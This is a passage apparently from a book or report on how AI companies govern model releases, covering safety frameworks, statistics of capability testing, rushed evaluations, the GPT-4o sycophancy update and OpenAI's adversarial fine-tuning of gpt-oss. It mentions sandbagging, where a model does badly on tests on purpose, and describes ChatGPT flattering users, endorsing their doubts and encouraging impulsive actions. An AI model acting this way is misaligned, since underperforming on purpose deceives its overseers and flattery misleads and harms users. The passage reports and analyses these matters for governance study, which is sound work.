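A rule like this depends on people obeying it. Microsoft could have made it harder to ignore by configuring its servers to block outside users until the safety board had recorded a decision. The board could still have made a bad decision, but engineers could not have bypassed it by accident.

OpenAI's directors also needed to hear directly from the safety board. If the safety board had sent them its decisions in writing, Toner would not have had to discover for herself that it had approved only one improvement, not three. The directors would also have learned of the test in India from a written record, without Altman having to mention it. McCauley told the court that the directors had little confidence in the information they received. She concluded from this that governments should regulate advanced AI more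 strongly, because it was "very suboptimal" for such decisions to depend on one chief executive.

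## Written thresholds and who must be told inside the company, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft never published their thresholds for sending a model to their Deployment Safety Board. Anthropic published its own thresholds in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed that December with the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, with the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, other companies promised to do the same. Twelve had done so by late 2025 and six had broken their promise, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

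With a safety framework, a company makes part of the release decision before the model exists. In 2019, nobody at OpenAI argued for holding back GPT-2 until it had startled the staff. Under a framework, specialists run the tests whether or not anyone is alarmed. But people still have to interpret the results, and executives at Anthropic and OpenAI still make the final decision.

### Anthropic's procedure

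Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind. The others cover AI systems that could sabotage important work entrusted to them, and systems that could automate research, including AI research.

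When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. If it only uses such a model internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. Every three to six months, it must also publish a Risk Report that covers all its public models and the riskier internal ones.

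Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Other staff then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. The draft and the internal criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. They must then "promptly" send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors.

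The board therefore usually has no say in the decision and is informed afterwards. It has a veto only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning that its models add little to the danger from other companies' systems. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the report. A veto is a good safeguard here because any developer with a careless rival can make that argument.

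However, the duty to inform the board is tied to Risk Reports, not launches. If Anthropic released a much stronger model between two reports, it would have to publish an analysis, but the policy would not require anyone to tell the directors first. A new chat interface for an existing model, which is roughly what ChatGPT was, would not require even the analysis. Anthropic's executives must brief the Trust regularly and may well brief the board before a launch anyway, but briefing the board would be voluntary, as it was when OpenAI's executives could have briefed theirs in 2022.

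Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and they can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board receives a quarterly summary of these reports and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. OpenAI's board heard of the Indian test of GPT-4 only by chance, so a formal reporting channel is an improvement.

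Earlier versions of the policy were stricter in some ways. They grouped the required safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model under its ordinary ASL-2 safeguards only if the model was sufficiently far below the thresholds. Otherwise the model needed ASL-3 safeguards. Executives also had to share a decision to proceed with the board and the Trust before acting on it, whereas they can now share it afterwards. Anthropic still calls its current protections against weapons misuse "ASL-3".

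### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds. A model at "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at "Critical" could open new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI first gave a "Critical" rating in 2026, to GPT-6 Astra. The company defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

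OpenAI requires testing for any frontier model it plans to release, any agent for internal use that substantially advances what its systems can do, and any existing model it wants to offer in a significantly different way, such as through downloadable weights. Staff begin with automated tests. If a model scores above a preset level, they may follow up with expert red-teaming or trials involving people. They put the results in a Capabilities Report and describe the protections in a Safeguards Report.

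Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff that questions the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process and can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's directors therefore have more formal power over an individual launch than Anthropic's do. But they can only use it in time if they know about the launch, and the framework doesn't set a deadline for telling them.

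In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to release only models that scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and it tracked persuasion as a danger. OpenAI replaced that version in 2025, dropping the lower risk levels and the persuasion category.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the third version of its framework, from September 2025, they cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Its staff regularly run "early warning" tests with a lower alert threshold, which a model is meant to reach before it reaches a Critical Capability Level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the Critical Capability Level, and Google began preparing a response.

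If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, the developers must write a safety case, and "the appropriate corporate governance body" must find it adequate before general release. Google had named some of these bodies in its February 2025 version, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, whose members are insiders. The third version extended the safety-case requirement to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. The framework gives the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, no part in approving a launch. Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a threshold and poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public.

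Meta and xAI describe their procedures in less detail. Meta's February 2025 framework starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the fully automated takeover of a well-defended company's network, and works back to the abilities that would make them possible. Senior decision-makers review the evidence, and Meta says it will stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of these outcomes. xAI planned to assign an owner to each risk. Its draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues found that the company removed them from the final version in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

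### What thirty failures can prove

To rule out a danger, a developer has to draw a conclusion from a model's failures. Suppose testers give a model 30 independent attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest success rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

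(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.095

The model could therefore succeed nearly 10% of the time. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 3/n after n attempts with no successes. The testers would need about 300 failed attempts in a row to bring that limit down to 1%.

At a success rate of 9.5% per attempt, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 86% chance of at least one success. This matters most for tasks like breaking into a computer, where the attacker knows immediately which attempt worked.

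The attempts also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Testers might reach 30 attempts by giving a model three tries at each of ten tasks. If all three tries at a task always turned out the same way, the testers would in effect have only ten results, and the upper limit would rise to 26%.

Weak elicitation is a worse problem, because the limit applies only to the model as the testers used it. If better prompts and tools made the model five times as likely to succeed, the limit would be almost 48%. Running more trials with the same poor prompts would only measure the weaker set-up more precisely. The difference between what testers get out of a model and what it can do is called the elicitation gap, and nobody can measure it directly without finding the better method.

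Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had run some of its tests without basic elicitation techniques, according to the page where it records changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026). These included chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through a problem step by step, and best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated its models, but both techniques were well known, and an attacker could have used them.

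Anthropic originally had fixed rules for such uncertainty. It was supposed to spend 1% of compute on elicitation and keep a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). It abandoned both rules in October 2024. Testers now had to match the effort they expected from attackers, which is a better aim than a fixed percentage but much harder to check. As for the safety margin, Anthropic said its techniques couldn't support confident predictions.

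A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeating the test would not reveal this either.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. It said it could no longer clearly do so for Opus 4, but had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold.

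In a trial described in the system card, people spent up to two days writing plans to acquire a biological weapon. One group used only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders gave the internet-only group's plans an average score of 25%, compared with 63% for the group with Opus 4 and 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day. Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3. Each group had only about ten people, so the averages were quite uncertain.

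The trial made it hard to argue that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold, and under version 2.2 that was enough to require the safeguards. It did not show whether anyone in the Opus 4 group could have grown or spread a pathogen, since laboratory work requires skills that a written plan doesn't test. Anthropic also could not convert a 38-point improvement in plans into a probability of an attack.

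Anthropic added misuse classifiers that checked users' questions and the model's answers for help with such weapons. It offered rewards to people who found ways around them, and tightened security around the weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its servers. The classifiers could also block some harmless requests from users who asked about these subjects for good reasons.

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Version 2.2 no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skills and access to steal a model. Anthropic said the weapons threat depended on large numbers of people having unguarded access, which was more likely to come from a trick that defeated the classifiers than from theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic changed the standard just before first having to meet it,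 and outsiders could not tell whether it would have met the old one.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. It treated the agent as "High" in biology and chemistry. A model met that threshold if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it would give a novice meaningful help that enabled them to create a known biological or chemical threat.

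In February, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. The warning appeared in the system card for deep research, a tool that wrote reports from web sources. OpenAI later tested ChatGPT agent on long questions about making biological threats, on troubleshooting laboratory work, and on practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down. It said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause such harm, but it took precautions anyway.

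The uncertainty was greater for an agent than for a chatbot. In a question-and-answer test, the tester decides what to ask next, but an agent can find the papers, compare the methods and choose the next step itself. A novice might therefore get more help from an agent than its scores on individual questions suggest, or might still fail in the laboratory. OpenAI had not measured this directly.

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and monitored its conversations. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checked whether the agent's answers were dangerous. OpenAI could suspend or report users who seemed to want a weapon. These measures would probably stop most casual attempts, but OpenAI couldn't prove by launching the agent that they would stop a patient expert.

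In both cases the developer rightly added protections because it could not show that the model was safe without them. Both companies could do this without cancelling a launch, since they had prepared their safeguards in time. The two decisions are therefore good evidence that a framework can make a company add protections when the results are ambiguous, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a launch if the protections weren't ready.

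### Grading the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, published grades for the twelve frameworks. They derived 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four groups of equal weight. Companies could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher first assessed three of the groups and another assessed the fourth, governance. Two others then checked all 780 scores.

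| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

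The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. It would score three times the median, so the low grades can't all be due to an impossible standard. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow practices from older industries without any new science. Most had no senior officer dedicated to risk, while Anthropic scored 75% for having one.

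Anthropic leads OpenAI only because of its governance score. OpenAI would have led by 33% to 29% on the average of the other three groups. Meta's ranking above Google DeepMind also depends on the method. AI Lab Watch, a rival assessment that looked at what the companies did as well as what they promised in their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

SaferAI graded only what companies promised in writing, so a company would score well for a detailed document even if it ignored it, and badly for a vague one even if its habits were careful. xAI got credit for promising to share test results, although it released Grok 4 without a system card. The researchers also could not judge whether a threshold was set at the right level. The grades are partly out of date because Anthropic's grade applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

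### Vague thresholds

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the established practice in risk management is to set the criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before analysing the risk. A company that doesn't do this can decide what is acceptable after seeing what it has built.

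Developers reply that nobody knows enough to be precise, and that a poorly chosen number would be worse than a good description. Anthropic says it can't yet say in much detail in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its experience with automated AI research, where it tried to be precise, supports this.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It revised the threshold's definition in April and July. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has crossed the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making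 two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double speed.

METR, a nonprofit that began as the team that tested GPT-4 at the Alignment Research Center, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. The threshold of 2 lies well inside that range, so even a numerical threshold and excellent access to the data did not give a clear answer.

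In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before Anthropic's statement to the regulator, reported that the model probably had not met it. The two statements are compatible, but readers needed both to understand whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

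### Companies that grade themselves

The people who apply these frameworks work for the company that wants to launch the model. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in November 2026 was Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders. He could propose changes to the policy, interpret it and approve launches under it, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. Nobody outside the company could have been sure whether he did this conscientiously, and his job combined roles that banks, for example, usually separate.

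The internal criticism in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the sabotage assessment, even though that assessment is about whether Claude models can be trusted. Claude may spot errors that people miss, but its approval should count for very little.

Anthropic responds that it invites outsiders to check. It must obtain an external review if a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public Risk Report leaves out information a safety researcher would need. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve them. METR's review was more than a formality, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

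But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published, and used it heavily. McCandlish, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would help competitors go faster too. That is a good reason to keep the details from rivals, but a company with something to hide would give the same reason. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, which is a useful safeguard.

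All regular Anthropic staff used to be entitled to the full Risk Report. Since July 2026, the company has had to show it to at least 200 employees and give the rest a lightly redacted version. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the information and the company's growth as reasons for the change. Two hundred people are still far more than a board could consult, and some of them will have enough expertise to object.

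### Adjusting to competitors

OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use another that is just as good. But if every developer had the same clause, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them. OpenAI's conditions slow this down, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

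Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had previously promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic replaced this promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has a model that has crossed the AI research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses its lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards are as strong.

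Neither promise applies when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it no longer has to. The old promise would have required the greatest sacrifice in this situation, and perhaps would also have done the most good.

Anthropic argued in its defence that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace of development while the careful one lost its influence and its ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument holds if rivals would add more risk than the pause removed, though nobody can measure either risk well. But a company that believes it is the most responsible in the industry will nearly always conclude that the others would be worse, so this reasoning would rarely lead it to pause.

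Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Encode, listed the abandoned commitment among his reasons for doubting Anthropic's character. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including strict filters on biology and a delay to its Mythos model. He has a point, since a company that only wanted to escape its promises would be unlikely to give up revenue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

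Anthropic also replaced some of its binding rules with a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to develop a method by January 2027 that could match the combined efforts of everyone in its reward programme at finding weaknesses in its weapons classifiers. Anthropic reported success in October 2026. Such goals produce useful work, but they don't specify what Anthropic will do with a dangerous model if it misses one.

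By late November, Anthropic was slowing down voluntarily. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. These delays are evidence that Anthropic was still willing to hold back after dropping the pledge. But Anthropic chose their length and can shorten them, and the policy gives its directors no written right to insist on more.

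## Short tests and harms the thresholds did not cover, 2024 to 2025

A safety framework sets out what staff must test for, but executives still choose the launch date. In 2024 and 2025, people at OpenAI complained that launch dates left too little time for testing. Google gave a new model to all its free users weeks before publishing any safety results. In April 2025, OpenAI released a routine update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, even though some of its testers had sensed that something was wrong.

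### A week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported that July, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. Three people familiar with the matter spoke to the newspaper anonymously. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process," and complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

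A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, it had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

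The launch party is weak evidence of carelessness, because companies book such events in advance and the staff expected GPT-4o to pass. The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour, because executives who could launch something that day whatever happened had less reason to ignore a bad result. But somebody still had to recognise a bad result in time, and the preparedness team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

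The disputed week covered only the tests for catastrophic abilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on the model from early March to late June 2024, so they continued after the launch. Some of that later work probably concerned multimedia features, which OpenAI held back at first to continue its safety work.

Similar complaints surfaced in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently allowed only days for evaluations. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the newer reasoning model o3, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources described less thorough testing and said OpenAI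 was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the decline, because by 2025 OpenAI had ready-made automated tests and, with enough computers, could run many of them at once. Elicitation is harder to speed up, because testers have to find out why a model failed, improve the prompts or tools and try again. If each round takes four days, a week allows one round and six months allow about 45. Rushed testers can therefore ask every planned question and still underestimate what the model can do.

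### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, which is what Google calls a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish a safety report with every major release more powerful than existing models. Google had made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

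Google said it had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said Google wanted to release such models in a limited way, collect feedback and publish a model card at the production launch. But TIME reported that Google had already offered this one to all its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions.

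The model card appeared 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with specific results, which described "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Outsiders waited more than a month after the release for evidence about cyberattacks, where the model had reached Google's alert threshold.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that the company publishes one detailed technical report per model family, and that the next would follow once the 2.5 series was "generally available". Under this policy, Google could delay the report by calling a release a preview. OpenAI had also called ChatGPT a "research preview".

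In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish safety results on a fixed timetable and name its outside testers.

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its testers included the UK's AI Security Institute. But Google told TIME that it gave the institute the model only after the release. The late paperwork doesn't prove that Google's own tests were poor. The late access matters more, because the institute could not have influenced a launch that had already happened.

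Other developers had also published late or not at all. OpenAI released its deep research tool in February 2025 and the system card about three weeks later. It decided against a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model" and OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. That is a reasonable defence when the concern is catastrophic ability, since a weaker model adds little to the danger from a stronger one already on sale. It doesn't cover harms such as bad advice, which a weaker model can still give to millions of people.

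### The update that flattered users

By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Since May 2024, OpenAI had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model they were talking to. The next update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI expected the effect to be fairly subtle and did not announce the update in advance.

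OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, describes a training method much like the original ChatGPT's, but with several reward signals that score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. OpenAI sets the weight of each signal, and for this release it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

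A simplified version, with two signals, is:

total reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user approval

Here w is the weight on user approval. In an invented example, a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.2, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If w is 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. If w started at zero, two changes that each added 0.2 would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would train the model to flatter.

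OpenAI's early explanation was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

This behaviour is called sycophancy. Besides complimenting users, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had checked the model in four main ways before releasing it to everyone.

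| Check | What it looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, using fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| User trial | Ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use among a small group | Users seemed to like it |
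| Hands-on testing | The judgement of experienced staff | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

The user trial was an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the developer compares their reactions with those of other users. It was poorly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings as part of both the model's training and its evaluation, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. The ratings also reflected only how people felt immediately after an answer. For example, a user might give a thumbs-up when ChatGPT encouraged them to quit a job, then regret quitting a month later.

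The testers were uneasy about the update but the other results were good, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to override the testers' "vibe checks" on the basis of automated tests and A/B tests.

He is right that the testers deserved more attention, but they hadn't identified the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. For example, if one update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones, then an update that makes them uneasy has about a 14% chance of a serious fault. That wouldn't justify cancelling the update, but it would justify spending a few days finding out what bothered them. OpenAI has not mentioned any deadline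 that would have prevented this.

The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It monitored use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

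OpenAI did not say how many people the update had harmed, if any. At ChatGPT's scale, one serious mistake per million weekly users would have meant 500 serious mistakes. OpenAI said it had learned how many people now used ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which had been less common a year earlier. The same flaw could therefore do more damage in 2025 than in 2024.

The Preparedness Framework had no threshold for any of this. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the framework's revision that month no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Even the old persuasion category would probably not have helped, because people spread disinformation deliberately, whereas nobody at OpenAI or among its users had set out to make ChatGPT flatter people.

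OpenAI then changed its rules for approving launches. It had previously used its tests for faults such as deception and false answers mostly to track progress, not to block launches. It now promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before every launch, and to block a launch over the model's personality or reliability even if the only evidence was staff judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

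These rules address the mistake, because testers no longer need a bad score to justify an objection. But OpenAI did not say who would give the approval or whether anyone could overrule that person, and it did not promise to tell the public when it blocked an update.

### A model that OpenAI could not recall

OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old GPT-4o. That summer it was preparing gpt-oss, its first language model in years with downloadable weights. Once people had downloaded the weights, OpenAI would not be able to withdraw the model. It had already postponed the release in June, and Altman attributed the delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025).

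On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, Altman announced a second delay, saying OpenAI needed more time to run safety tests and review high-risk areas. "[O]nce weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote (Gizmodo, 2025). OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August, about three weeks late.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explain that developers of open models usually report how often a model refuses harmful requests. That rate is a poor guide to what will happen once people can train the refusals away. The researchers imagined a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

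They first rewarded the larger of the two gpt-oss models for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained one version for biology. It had a web browser and practised answering biology questions and finding errors that o3 had inserted into laboratory instructions. They trained another version on 264 hacking puzzles, giving it a browser and standard hacking tools but blocking websites that contained the solutions. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

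For comparison, they used o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold. For biology, they also used three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The extra training considerably improved the model's biology scores, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower on the rest. On outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. Overall, it was the strongest of the open models, but on most of the biology tests at least one other open model already came close to the ordinary gpt-oss.

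The hacking version improved very little. It scored below o3, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for weaknesses might manage that many attempts, but repeated failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

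OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either area, even after this training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang also examined the method. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked as most urgent. Its changes included adding training data on laboratory errors and a new test using unpublished laboratory instructions. The outside reviewers therefore influenced the evidence before the release, which the British institute could not do for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

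Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the model. The researchers did not give rival open models the same dangerous training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk. But they used fairly simple tools and small training datasets, while a real attacker can keep the weights for years and apply methods that did not exist in 2025. Their main point of comparison, o3, was also uncertain because testers had reportedly had only days to evaluate it.

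Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss. Once OpenAI added them to the comparison, it found that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The other companies' releases had lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss without changing how much it could help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues recognise this weakness of marginal risk as a measure and recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

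### Reviewing routine updates

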